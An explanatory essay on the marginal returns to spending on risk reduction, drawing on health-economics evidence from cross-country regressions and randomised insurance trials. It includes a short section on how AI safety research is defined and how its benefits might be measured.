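# Returns to additional spending on risk reduction: when does more money buy better outcomes?

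## What it means for money to reduce a risk

Governments, companies and charities pay for ambulances, crash barriers and vaccines to make bad events rarer or less harmful. Lately they have also funded research meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. The return on this spending is the resulting fall in risk. Health economists have tried for decades to measure it, often by estimating how many deaths a change in a health budget prevents. Regulators make similar estimates before they issue safety rules.

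Money can reduce a risk in two ways. Direct investment pays for a service or measure aimed at the risk, such as hospital care or factory inspection. Other money changes the socioeconomic determinants of the risk, which are living conditions such as income, education, housing and work.

Few people doubt that some spending on risk reduction works, since hospitals need money to treat patients, but the benefit of spending more is much less clear. *Death by austerity?*, a study of health spending cuts in Italy, notes that estimates of the benefit of extra health spending vary widely, partly because they come from different times and places and use different methods.

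### From the budget to the outcome

Spending reduces a risk only if three steps succeed. The money has to buy inputs, such as nurses, scanners or, in AI research, scientists and computing power. People have to use those inputs to deliver a service, and the service has to change what happens to people. Each step can fail while the others go well.

Extra money can fail to buy extra inputs. If a region has a fixed number of trained nurses this year, doubling the nursing budget mostly raises nurses' pay. A budget can outgrow a field's absorptive capacity, which is the amount of new money the field can use well with the people, institutions and ideas it has. Public money can also replace private money. If a state clinic opens and patients stop paying a private doctor, public spending rises but the town gets little new care.

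Delivery fails when the organisation between the funder and the public is weak. In *Weak Links in the Chain*, Filmer, Hammer and Pritchett (2000) examined why primary health care programmes in poor countries had disappointing results. They argue that without enough institutional capacity, health spending may produce little actual provision, even when it goes to the right services. A ministry can pay for a clinic's staff and medicines, for example, and patients can still find the clinic closed.

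Even after a service is delivered, it may not improve health. A government may buy advanced hospital equipment while its citizens die of illnesses that a village nurse could have caught. Or it may buy something useful without what people need to use it, such as a clinic with no road to it. Sometimes health does improve, but the improvement doesn't appear in the statistics. Researchers rely on death counts because those are the easiest data to get, but, as *Estimating Social Variation in the Health Effects of Changes in Health Care* points out, the benefit of treating hearing or vision problems may be almost entirely in quality of life.

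A finding of "no effect" is therefore hard to interpret. A study may find no link between budgets and deaths because the treatment doesn't work, because of a hiring bottleneck, or because the ministry is badly run. Giving up on the treatment would make sense only in the first case.

### The next dollar and the average dollar

Suppose a city of one million people faces a 10% chance of a catastrophic flood over the coming year, and each $100 million spent on flood defences halves the remaining risk. The first $100 million lowers the risk to 5%, the second to 2.5%, and the third to 1.25%.

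| Total spent | Remaining risk | Fall bought by the latest $100 million | Average fall per $100 million so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | – | – |
| $100 million | 5% | 5 points | 5 points |
| $200 million | 2.5% | 2.5 points | 3.75 points |
| $300 million | 1.25% | 1.25 points | 2.9 points |
| $400 million | 0.6% | 0.6 points | 2.3 points |

The average return is the total fall in risk divided by the total spent. The marginal return is the fall in risk bought by the next unit of money, given what the city has already spent. After three steps, the average return is 2.9 points per $100 million, but the next $100 million buys only 0.6 points. A mayor who used the average to predict the effect of that next $100 million would expect almost five times the actual reduction. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns: each further unit of money buys a smaller fall in risk than the one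 before.

The table follows a curve called a risk function, which gives the remaining risk at each level of spending. If *x* is the total spent in units of $100 million, the remaining risk is 10% × (½)^*x*. Some economic models of AI risk use this kind of exponential curve.

Researchers often report the elasticity instead, which is the percentage change in an outcome associated with a 1% change in spending. *Death by austerity?* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) by Gallet and Doucouliagos that put the elasticity of mortality with respect to health spending at about −0.13. In a country where 800 people per 100,000 die each year, 1% more health spending would be associated with about one fewer death per 100,000.

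Elasticities have no units, so a researcher can use them to compare countries with different currencies and death rates. But they can make falling returns look like improving ones. In the flood example, the elasticity goes from about −0.7 after $100 million to about −2.1 after $300 million, while the marginal return falls by three quarters. This happens because one percent of the budget is a bigger sum at $300 million, and it removes a bigger share of a much smaller risk.

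Risk functions can have other shapes too. If a city replaces a hundred identical dangerous junctions one at a time, risk falls steadily because each replacement costs the same and prevents the same number of crashes. Marginal and average returns are then equal. We would expect diminishing returns where a competent planner buys the best measures first.

Some risks have a threshold below which spending does nothing, just as half a flood wall keeps out no water. Small pilot projects on such a problem will all look like failures, and a sceptic who extrapolates from them will underestimate what a full-scale project would achieve.

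There can also be a floor, a part of the risk that money cannot remove with existing methods. A floor is hard to detect while the total risk is still far above it. Suppose no defence could remove one percentage point of the city's 10% flood risk, and each $100 million halved the other nine. The first $100 million would bring the total down to 5.5%, compared with 5% without a floor. Few real datasets are precise enough to distinguish between those two curves, although they lead to very different advice about the fifth or sixth $100 million. Research is the one kind of spending that may lower the floor, by finding new methods.

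Real curves are less regular than any of these. *Understanding the role of welfare state characteristics for health and inequalities*, a review, describes one study in which initial spending on social policy raised life expectancy but spending beyond a certain level added little. For England, *Estimating health system opportunity costs* estimated the relation between spending and outcomes at five points of the distribution, whereas the usual method estimates a single average. The relation differed both within geographical areas and within clinical fields. A study that finds large gains in a poor district can therefore be consistent with one that finds almost none in a rich district, since the two may cover different parts of the same curve.

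### Why useful spending can look useless

Imagine two districts. The healthier one spends $1,000 per person on health care and loses 6 people per 1,000 each year. The other has an older, sicker population and would lose 12 per 1,000 on the same budget. The government therefore gives it $2,000 per person, and deaths fall to 10 per 1,000. The extra money saves two lives per 1,000 people each year, but in a simple comparison of the two districts, the one that spends twice as much has a death rate two thirds higher.

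Economists call spending endogenous when it responds to the risk it is meant to reduce. This is common because sensible governments send money where the need is. Districts with more deaths also spend more because people often need expensive intensive care in their last months. *The marginal benefits of healthcare spending in the Netherlands* deals with this by separating the costs of patients' last year of life from each area's other spending, and relating deaths only to the other spending. Without this correction, the estimate would understate how much extra money reduces deaths. The correction's weakness is that it assumes preventing deaths leaves the average cost of a last year of life unchanged.

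The bias can also make spending look more effective than it is. Rich districts may spend more on hospitals and also have residents who eat better and smoke less. Researchers may then attribute to hospital spending some of the health benefits of those habits.

Good studies look for differences or changes in spending that are unrelated to how sick people were. *Long-term returns to local health-care spending* uses people who had a heart attack away from home. Visitors get the hospital care that the region pays for but don't share its residents' health, so comparing visitors across regions comes closer to measuring the effect of the money. The comparison could still be misleading if frailer people tended to visit high-spending regions. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* examines work on 152 areas and 23 clinical categories that uses instrumental variables, which are factors that change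 spending and can affect deaths only through spending. The statistics are routine, and most of the argument is about whether a given factor meets that condition. When a budget changes for reasons unrelated to the outcome, researchers call it a natural experiment.

### What a reduction is worth

Once a study has established what the money bought, somebody has to decide whether that was worth the price. Two units dominate these decisions.

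The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) combines length and quality of life. One QALY is one year in full health, or the equivalent in partial health, such as two years at a quality of life of 0.5. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology gives the example of Helen, who is 55 and has a long-term illness that puts her quality of life at 0.61. Untreated, she would live three more years, or 1.83 QALYs. With treatment, she would live five years at 0.97, or 4.85 QALYs, a gain of 3.02. If the treatment cost £60,000 more than the alternative, the health service would pay just under £20,000 for each QALY gained.

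Whether that is a good buy depends on what else the money could do. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends which treatments the National Health Service should fund, compares the cost per QALY with a threshold. In April 2026 the government raised that threshold from £20,000–30,000 to £25,000–35,000. The Treasury uses £70,000 in its own appraisals, but that figure estimates what a QALY is worth to society, whereas NICE works within a fixed budget. If NICE approves a treatment that costs more per QALY than the care the money is taken from, patients as a whole lose health. Estimates of what the service pays for a QALY elsewhere come mostly from studies of how deaths respond to budgets.

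For accidents and pollution, regulators more often use the value of a statistical life, which is what people or governments will pay for small cuts in the risk of death, expressed per death avoided. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $100 on average to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. The economist Alan Krupnick explains in Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* that, despite its name, the figure is the value of reducing a person's risk of death "by a little bit", and that it isn't used to work out what a particular person's survival is worth.

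These units matter politically. In January 2026 the EPA said it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of its rules on fine particles and ozone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026). The Trump administration called earlier estimates misleading because they gave specific figures without ranges. Under the previous administration, the agency had claimed up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent on reducing fine particles. That was an average return, so it doesn't show how much benefit a slightly stricter limit would have brought. But without a benefit figure, there is no dollar amount to compare with a rule's cost.

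Suppose the flood in the example would kill 1,000 of the city's million residents. The first $100 million prevents 50 deaths on average, at $2 million each. The second prevents them at $4 million each, the third at $8 million and the fourth at $16 million. The first $300 million clearly worked, since it cut the risk from 10% to 1.25%. Another $100 million would still halve the remaining risk. But if the city values a statistical life at $10 million and counts only deaths, it should stop after the third $100 million. Whether spending has worked, whether more would work and whether more is worth the price are separate questions, and people often answer one with evidence about another. For example, the average cost of all four steps is about $4.3 million per death prevented, well below $10 million, even though the fourth step is not worth its price.

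### AI safety research as a thing to buy

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (making systems behave as people intend), interpretability (finding out how a system turns inputs into outputs) and evaluation (testing systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour). Capability research is meant to make AI systems more capable.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) draws the line in much the same place, describing safety research as work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". But it also describes better reliability in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, as both a safeguard and a help to adoption, so spending on reliability could reasonably be counted on either side of the line. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding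 and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) finds no consensus on what belongs to the field. It argues for counting all work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, while many researchers reserve the term for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. Anyone who adds up "AI safety spending" has to choose a definition, and that choice changes both the total and the harm that the money should reduce.

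The last link of the chain is also harder to observe in AI safety than in a hospital. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI work, which demonstrates what a system can do, with safety work, which must give evidence of what a system will not do, even when someone tries to make it do so. On that view, a score of 99.9% on a safety test matters less than the 0.1% of cases that failed. A funder can count the researchers hired and the tests run, but for harms that have never happened, there is no death rate to check the result against.

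## Comparisons between countries and regions: income, living conditions and health spending

Health researchers can compare spending with death rates in nearly every country. Some governments spend less than 1% of national income on health and others more than 8%, a far wider range than any experiment could create. But countries with different health budgets also differ in almost everything else that keeps people alive, and most disputes over this evidence are about how well researchers have accounted for those differences.

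### Income and length of life

In *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975), the demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person. The resulting curve, now called the Preston curve, rises steeply among poor countries and flattens among rich ones. Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney (2006) redrew it with newer data and found that, outside the rich countries, average health still rises strongly with income.

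Infant deaths follow a similar pattern. Hanmer, Lensink and White, in *Infant and Child Mortality in Developing Countries*, fitted curves to figures from 115 countries between 1960 and 1997. These are the infant deaths per 1,000 births that their curves predict:

| Income per person | 1960s and 1970s | 1980s and 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | 185 | 151 |
| $500 | 98 | 76 |
| $1,000 | 68 | 52 |
| $2,000 | 48 | 35 |
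| $5,000 | 30 | 21 |

In the later period, a country with an income of $500 per person has 75 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births than a country with $150. A country with $5,000 has only 14 fewer than one with $2,000. Per extra dollar of income, the difference is more than 40 times larger between the two poorer countries. Elasticity alone is a poor guide to where a dollar does the most good, because it barely changes with income. At every level, 1% more income goes with roughly half a percent fewer infant deaths.

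The whole curve also moved down between the two periods, so a country in the later period could expect roughly 20 to 30% fewer infant deaths than one with the same income in the earlier period. Preston had found a similar shift in life expectancy, and he attributed only 10 to 25% of the world's gain between the 1930s and the 1960s to income growth. In sub-Saharan Africa, infant mortality fell from 107 to 96 per 1,000 between the 1980s and the 1990s, even though incomes also fell. Something other than income was reducing infant deaths, and vaccines, clean water and medical knowledge are likely candidates.

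Comparing countries at a single date can miss the effect of money on health when the benefits are delayed. In the early 1960s Oman had 210 infant deaths per 1,000 births, while the two countries closest to it in income had about 140. By the late 1990s Oman's rate was 22, compared with 20 in the countries then closest to it in income. Hanmer and colleagues point out that Arab oil states spent much of their new wealth on social provision, but that the benefits took time to arrive.

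### Filmer and Pritchett on child mortality

National income pays for food, housing and schools as well as clinics, so the Preston curve cannot show what a bigger health budget would do. Filmer and Pritchett (1999) studied that question in *The impact of public spending on health*. They ran regressions on national figures for 1990 to estimate how deaths before the first and fifth birthdays varied with each factor, holding the others fixed.

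Income per person, income inequality, women's education, ethnic division and main religion explained about 95% of the differences in child mortality between countries, and income seems to account for most of that. In a later sample of 91 countries, *Public spending and outcomes* (Rajkumar and Swaroop, 2008) explained 88% of the differences using only income per person and public health spending.

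After Filmer and Pritchett accounted for the other factors, differences in public health spending explained less than one-seventh of 1% of the differences in mortality. The estimated effect of spending was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, it implied that a developing country with average income spent $50,000 to $100,000 of public money per child death averted. In the working-paper version, *Child mortality and public spending on health* (1997), they compared this with the typical cost of medical measures against the main causes of child death, which was $10 to $4,000 per death averted.

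Known treatments can save a child's life for a few thousand dollars at most, yet governments seem to spend at least ten times as much on health for each child saved. Filmer and Pritchett offer three possible explanations: governments may buy the wrong services, public clinics may merely replace private ones, or the state may be bad at turning money into care.

Their most quoted figure, one-seventh of 1%, is easy to misread. It is the share of the variation in child mortality between countries that is associated with spending. That variation is very large: in Rajkumar and Swaroop's sample, child mortality ranges from under 4 to 290 deaths per 1,000 births. According to Rajkumar and Swaroop's summary of the earlier results, doubling public health spending from 3% to 6% of national income would lower child mortality by 9 to 13%. This change is small compared with the differences between countries,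 but in a country where 80,000 young children die each year, a 9% reduction would mean 7,200 fewer deaths.

Rich countries tend to have both richer households and better public services. When income and spending rise together, a regression has trouble separating their effects, and a measure of how much spending explains beyond income leaves out whatever the two explain jointly.

Hanmer and colleagues wrote partly in reply to Filmer and Pritchett. They suspected that results in this literature depended on which factors a researcher included, so they estimated more than 420,000 equations with different combinations of factors. Income per person reliably lowered infant and child mortality across these equations, as did indicators of health, education and equality between men and women. They also found immunisation to be a cheap way to save lives. These results conflict less with Filmer and Pritchett's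 than they seem to, because an indicator such as immunisation describes a service that people received, whereas Filmer and Pritchett measured budgets. Hanmer and colleagues accept that much health spending in developing countries may be badly targeted.

Two International Monetary Fund papers also suggest that the effects of public health spending vary considerably around the average. *Does Higher Government Spending Buy Better Results in Education and Health Care?* (1999) covers 50 developing and formerly communist countries and links lower infant and child mortality to how governments divide their spending within the health sector. *Public Spending on Health Care and the Poor* (2001), which covers over 70 countries, finds that public spending does more for the health of the poor than of the rich, and that the link is stronger in low-income countries.

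Other comparisons disagree widely. Gani's *Health care financing and health outcomes in Pacific Island countries* uses data on seven countries from 1990 to 2002 and estimates that 10% more public health spending per person is associated with 6.6% fewer infant deaths. The method controls for permanent differences between the countries, but other improvements in those years could account for some of the effect, and seven countries is a very small sample. Kamiya, an economist at Osaka University, used data on 141 developing countries and found that income and sanitation reduce child mortality but government health spending does not.

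Kamiya's analysis finds no effect from health spending, but it also finds none from immunisation coverage, skilled birth attendants or the number of doctors. Much better evidence shows that measles vaccine keeps children from dying of measles. If a method cannot detect the effect of vaccination, its failure to detect an effect from health spending is weak evidence that the spending is useless.

### Spending where government works

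Rajkumar and Swaroop directly tested one of Filmer and Pritchett's explanations, that corrupt or incompetent governments waste health money. If so, spending should have a larger effect where government is better. They used 228 observations from 1990, 1997 and 2003. They measured the quality of government with ratings by experts at a commercial risk-rating firm, who score corruption from 0 (worst) to 6 (best) and the civil service from 0 to 4.

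Their equation lets the elasticity of child mortality change with the rating. With the corruption score it works out at about 0.083 − 0.087 × score. They then evaluated it for a country with an average rating and for countries one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) below and above it:

| Quality of government | Elasticity, by corruption score | Elasticity, by civil service score |
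|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | −0.08 (not distinguishable from zero) | −0.03 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Average | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| One standard deviation above average | −0.32 | −0.32 |

If a country with average corruption raised public health spending from 3.3% of national income, the sample average, to 4.3%, a 30% increase in spending, child mortality would fall by about 5%. The paper's introduction describes the coefficient of −0.20 as the effect of spending one more percentage point of national income, but because the equation uses logarithms, it is the effect of 1% more spending. Taken literally, the introduction understates the effect by a factor of about 25.

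Rajkumar and Swaroop illustrate the mechanism with a survey of 250 primary schools in Uganda. On average, the schools received only 13% of the money budgeted for their non-wage costs. The rest disappeared on the way from the finance ministry or went to other uses. A researcher who compared the official budget with pupils' results might conclude that school supplies don't help children, even though most of the money was never spent on supplies.

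Government quality may not be what makes the difference, since well-governed countries also tend to be rich and to have better-trained nurses. Rajkumar and Swaroop therefore let the effect of spending vary with income as well, and the role of corruption hardly changed. The result also held when they left out developed countries. To account for governments that spend more because more children are dying, they used countries' legal traditions, such as British common law or French civil law, as instruments for spending. The result held again, though they concede that no instrument of this kind will convince everyone. Legal traditions could affect children in other ways, such as through women's property rights.

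Rajkumar and Swaroop's estimates don't fully support their conclusion that extra health spending in badly governed countries "will be ineffective". The estimate of −0.08 is uncertain enough that the true value might be zero or −0.15. Even a low elasticity can mean many lives saved where child mortality is high. Suppose a badly governed country loses 150 children per 1,000 births and a well-governed one loses 6. If the estimates in the table are right, 10% more spending would save 1.2 children per 1,000 births in the badly governed country and 0.2 in the other. The badly governed country also probably has a much smaller health budget, so its extra 10% costs less. Rajkumar and Swaroop give good reasons to think that corruption wastes health money, but they don't show that a donor who wants to save the most children should send the money to well-governed countries.

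### From an elasticity to the price of health

To decide which treatments to pay for, health ministries in poor countries need to know what their existing budgets buy at the margin. Ochalek, Lomas and Claxton (2018) calculated this for 97 countries in *Estimating health opportunity costs in low-income and middle-income countries*. They measured health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness, and averting one is roughly equivalent to gaining a QALY.

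They start from a model by Bokhari and colleagues with data on 127 countries in 2000, which uses several instruments to separate the effect of spending from governments' responses to bad health. One is military spending by neighbouring countries. When its neighbours arm, a government tends to spend more on its own army and has less left for health, for reasons unrelated to how sick its people are. The model also uses the balance between consumption and investment in the economy, and measures of the quality of a country's institutions.

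On average, 1% more health spending reduces deaths of children under five by 0.33%, deaths of adult women by 0.17%, deaths of adult men by 0.18% and total DALYs by 0.21%. The child figure is nearly twice the 0.18% that Rajkumar and Swaroop found in their simplest regression, as we would expect if endogenous spending had made that regression understate the benefit.

To get a price, Ochalek and colleagues apply these percentages to each country's own deaths, illness and health budget in 2015. The calculation is:

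cost per DALY averted = 1% of the government's health budget ÷ DALYs averted by that 1%

For example, an imaginary country has 40 million people with an average income of $1,000, and its government spends 3% of national income on health, or $1.2 billion. Each year 80,000 young children die, and the population as a whole loses 20 million DALYs. Raising health spending by 1% costs $12 million.

| Elasticity | What $12 million averts | Cost of each |
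|---|---|---|
| −0.14 (child deaths, low end from Filmer and Pritchett) | 112 child deaths | $107,000 |
| −0.20 (child deaths, high end from Filmer and Pritchett) | 160 child deaths | $75,000 |
| −0.33 (child deaths, Ochalek and colleagues) | 264 child deaths | $45,000 |
| −0.21 (DALYs, Ochalek and colleagues) | 42,000 DALYs | $290 |

With Ochalek and colleagues' elasticities, the same $12 million works out at $45,000 per child death averted, which looks almost as wasteful as Filmer and Pritchett's estimate suggested, but only $290 per DALY averted, which looks like a bargain. The two results differ because a health budget also treats adults and relieves illness that doesn't kill, while the cost per child death counts all of that spending as if it went to preventing child deaths. So a good part of the gap between $50,000 and $4,000 may come from dividing the whole budget by one of its benefits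 rather than from waste.

The formula also shows why averting a DALY costs less in poor countries, even if the elasticity is the same everywhere. If the imaginary country had ten times the budget and half the illness, increasing spending by 1% would cost $120 million and avert 21,000 DALYs, or about $5,700 per DALY.

The World Health Organization used to promote a rule of thumb that a treatment was cost-effective if it averted a DALY for no more than three times national income per person, and very cost-effective if it did so for no more than that income. Ochalek and colleagues' estimates tend to fall below even the lower threshold. In the imaginary country, a treatment at $3,000 per DALY would count as cost-effective under the rule. If the ministry paid for it by cutting other care that averts a DALY for every $290 spent, the population would lose about ten years of healthy life for each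 one it gained.

These estimates depend on the instruments, and institutional quality is a doubtful instrument because institutions may also affect health directly. Rajkumar and Swaroop cite research in which governance has a strong direct effect on infant mortality, and they find that it changes what each dollar of spending achieves. Their regressions do not detect a separate direct effect of corruption, so the objection isn't decisive. But Ochalek and colleagues acknowledge that no test can directly establish that an instrument is valid, and they apply percentages from 2000 to budgets from 2015. Their cost estimates are accurate enough to reveal a rule that is wrong by a factor of ten, but probably not to decide between two treatments when the choice is close. Better methods are available for England, where researchers have data on budgets and deaths for each local area.

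### The United States

The United States is the standard example of a rich country that spends heavily on health without getting better results. In *Health at a Glance 2025*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, puts American health spending in 2024 at nearly $15,000 per person, about two and a half times the OECD average. American life expectancy was 78.4 years in 2023, almost three years below the OECD average.

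The extra health spending in the United States may still improve health. Americans pay higher prices for the same drugs and procedures, so part of the extra money doesn't buy more care. They also die more often from overdoses, shootings and car crashes, which hospitals can do little to prevent. But the comparison does show that high health spending doesn't guarantee a long life expectancy.

Changes over time within the country look better. RevCycleIntelligence's *Increase in Healthcare Spending Yielded Better Health Outcomes* describes research in *Health Affairs* on spending and illness between 1996 and 2016, when annual spending grew by $1.4 trillion. Across all causes of illness, the median estimate was $114,339 of extra spending per DALY averted. For 22 of the 34 conditions studied more closely, chosen for their high costs or heavy burden of illness, higher spending per case went with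 better outcomes per case, at less than $100,000 per DALY averted for 11 conditions and more than $500,000 for eight. For breast cancer, outcomes improved while spending per case fell by 27%.

These ratios count every improvement in outcomes per case as an effect of spending, even though milder cases or healthier habits could explain some of it. They can also count a worsening that spending did not cause. For example, the burden of drug use disorders per case more than doubled over the period, but treatment centres are unlikely to be responsible for the opioids that reached the street.

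### Is medical care only 10 to 20 percent of health?

Writers on health policy often claim that medical care accounts for only 10 to 20 percent of health, and that behaviour and living conditions account for much of the rest. Many treat this as a reason to move money from hospitals to housing or schools.

The claim draws on several earlier papers. In *Actual Causes of Death in the United States*, McGinnis and Foege (1993) classified deaths in 1990 by what had caused the disease rather than by the disease itself. They attributed about 400,000 deaths to tobacco, 300,000 to diet and inactivity, and 100,000 to alcohol, but gave no share for medical care. The 10% figure comes from *The Case for More Active Policy Attention to Health Promotion* (McGinnis, Williams-Russo and Knickman, 2002), which attributed 40% of early deaths to behaviour, 30% to genes, 15% to social circumstances, 10% to shortfalls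 in medical care and 5% to environmental exposures.

The 10% is an estimate of deaths caused by shortfalls in care, meaning care that is missing or bad. It leaves out all the deaths that care already prevents. For example, if everyone with type 1 diabetes in a country gets insulin, shortfalls in insulin treatment account for 0% of deaths there, even though nearly all of these patients would die without it.

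The 20% comes from the County Health Rankings, a University of Wisconsin programme that compared the health of American counties. For years it gave clinical care a weight of 20%, health behaviours 30%, social and economic factors 40% and the physical environment 10%. The programme's staff chose these weights using research and expert judgement. Even perfect weights would describe only differences between counties. If every county had an equally good ambulance service, ambulances would explain none of the differences, however many lives they saved.

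Kaplan and Milstein (2019), in *Contributions of Health Care to Longevity*, compared four ways of estimating the shares of early deaths attributable to deficiencies in health care and to behaviour. The estimates ranged from 0% to 17% for health care and from 16% to 65% for behaviour. They concluded that the evidence converges on about 10% for health care. But one of the four methods starts from McGinnis's estimates and another uses the County Health Rankings, so the agreement is less independent than it might seem.

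In *Contributions of Public Health, Pharmaceuticals, and Other Medical Care to US Life Expectancy Changes, 1990–2015*, Buxbaum and colleagues (2020) examined why American life expectancy rose by 3.3 years over that period. They identified the 12 conditions that had changed it most, then used earlier research to divide the change in each among its likely causes. They attributed 44% of the total gain to public health measures and 48% to medical care (35% to drugs and 13% to other care), with −7% for other or unknown factors.

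The estimates that care accounts for a tenth of health and for half of it can both be right. Statins and blood pressure drugs reached patients all over the country, so they could add years to the average life while explaining little of the difference in health between counties. Buxbaum and colleagues' division also depends on judgement, because smoking fell in the same years that statin use rose, and both changes prevent heart attacks.

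Shares like these don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose 100 children a year die of measles in a district, and each of them died only because the child was both malnourished and unvaccinated. Feeding them all would have prevented all 100 deaths, and so would vaccinating them all. Each cause therefore accounts for 100% of the deaths, and the shares add up to 200%. A pie chart would have to split the deaths between the two causes, but the data give no basis for choosing the split. If either of two causes would have been enough to kill, removing only one saves nobody, so each accounts for 0%.

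A bigger problem is that we can't infer the effect of the next dollar from a cause's share of early deaths. Suppose researchers attribute 400 of a region's early deaths to poor living conditions and 100 to gaps in care. If $10 million spent on housing removed 0.5% of the harm from living conditions, it would prevent two deaths. If $10 million spent on clinics closed 5% of the gaps in care, it would prevent five. With other percentages, housing would prevent far more, so the comparison depends on how far the money shifts each cause. Genes have a 30% share in McGinnis's figures, but no housing or hospital budget changes them. Tobacco also has a large share, but a tax can reduce smoking while raising money. To learn how far money shifts living conditions, and how much health improves as a result, researchers have to change what people get and measure the effects, as they do in trials of cash,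 housing and social support.

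## Randomised experiments: paying for care and paying for living conditions

In a randomised experiment, people are picked at random to get the extra money or service. If researchers toss a coin for each of 10,000 people, the two groups will contain about the same share of smokers, diabetics and rich people. The groups will also be similar in ways nobody measured, which comparisons between countries can't ensure. A later difference in health therefore probably comes from the extra money or service.

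Researchers have run randomised trials of health insurance, safety inspections, housing vouchers and cash. Few were large enough to detect a change in deaths, yet people often read their results as proof that the money did nothing.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 0.5% of the people in a study would normally die within a year, and a programme cuts that rate by 10%, to 0.45%. With 10,000 people in each group, we would expect 50 deaths without the programme and 45 with it. But two groups of that size with identical risks would often differ by ten deaths by chance, so we could not tell whether the programme had worked.

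Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A trial's statistical power is its probability of finding a significant difference when an effect of a given size really exists. Most researchers aim for 80%. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

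Here p₁ and p₂ are the death rates without and with the programme. The 1.96 comes from the 5% rule and the 0.84 from the 80% target. With rates of 0.005 and 0.0045, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.00945 ÷ 0.00000025, or about 297,000 people per group. The whole trial would have to follow almost 600,000 people for one year.

| Death rate without the programme | True fall | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
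| 0.5% | 10% | 297,000 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 9,400 |
| 4% | 10% | 36,000 |
| 4% | 48% | 1,250 |

A trial needs roughly four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. It needs fewer people when the outcome is common than when it is rare, which is why many trials measure blood pressure or hospital visits instead of deaths.

The trial with 10,000 people per group would have less than a one in ten chance of detecting the 10% fall. Small trials that do find significant effects also tend to exaggerate them. Here, the gap would have to be about 19 deaths to be significant, so a significant result would show a fall of at least 38% when the true fall was 10%.

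We need the 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, to distinguish a programme that has no effect from a trial too small to detect one. If the interval runs from a 1% fall to a 1% rise, the programme has almost no effect on the outcome measured, but if it runs from a 40% fall to a 30% rise, we have learned very little.

### Paying for medical care

The RAND Health Insurance Experiment is the classic trial of whether more medical care improves health. *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later* (Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein, 2013) describes how it insured more than 5,800 people in about 2,000 American households between 1974 and 1981. The experiment randomly assigned families to plans that made them pay between nothing and 95% of their medical bills, up to a yearly limit. People with free care used considerably more of it,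 and total spending was roughly a third lower in the 95% group than in the free-care group.

Brook and colleagues (1983), in *Does Free Care Improve Adults' Health?*, compared the health of 3,958 adults after three or five years. Free care improved eyesight in people with poor vision and lowered diastolic pressure by 3 mm Hg in poor people with high blood pressure. They found no significant effect on eight other measures for the average participant. The confidence intervals were narrow enough to rule out all but small effects, but were wider for some subgroups.

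This is fairly good evidence that the extra care did little for the average person's health over a few years. But every family was protected against very large bills, so the experiment tested the extra visits and treatments people choose when care is free, not the value of hospital treatment for heart attacks. In the terms of the flood example, RAND measured the marginal return on care at a level of spending where everyone was already insured.

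Aron-Dine and colleagues also examine a weakness in the design. Families assigned to less generous plans were more likely to refuse or drop out. If sick people were especially reluctant to accept high charges, the families who stayed in those plans would have been healthier than average, and the comparison would understate the benefit of free care.

A later trial of hospital insurance in India also found almost no effect on health. Overcoming Bias (2021), the blog of the economist Robin Hanson, reports that the trial had 6.8 times as many subjects as RAND. Only three (0.46%) of the estimated effects on health were significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Hanson concludes that more medicine doesn't improve health on average. But Malani and colleagues, who ran the trial, report that many households were unable to use their insurance. This limits what the trial can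 show about the effects of hospital treatment.

The Oregon lottery tested insurance on people who had none. In 2008 the state had limited room in Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes, so it drew about 30,000 names from a waiting list. The sample included 74,922 adults, according to J-PAL's *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment in the United States*. Winning only allowed people to apply, and many didn't complete the process. *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, by Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues, found that winners were about 25 percentage points more likely than losers to have insurance in the following year.

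Medicaid clearly got people more care. NBER's *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports about 40% more emergency department visits over a year and a half. To measure health, *The Oregon experiment* (2013) used data on 6,387 adults who had won and 5,842 who hadn't, about two years after the lottery. These are its estimates of the effect of having Medicaid:

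| Outcome | Rate without winning | Effect, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 16.3% | −1.3 | −7.2 to +4.5 |
| High blood sugar | 5.1% | −0.9 | −2.4 to +0.6 |
| Positive screen for depression | 30.0% | −9.2 | −16.7 to −1.6 |

The trial's confidence intervals are compatible with no effect on physical health, but also with a fall of more than two fifths in the prevalence of high blood pressure and almost half in that of high blood sugar. Newspapers widely reported that Medicaid hadn't improved physical health. An editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, quoted by McCanne, a physician who supports public insurance, warned of a possible false negative because the study was short and included few people with chronic illnesses. That warning seems right, because the results for blood pressure and blood sugar are too imprecise to support firm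 conclusions. The trial does give good evidence that Medicaid reduces depression.

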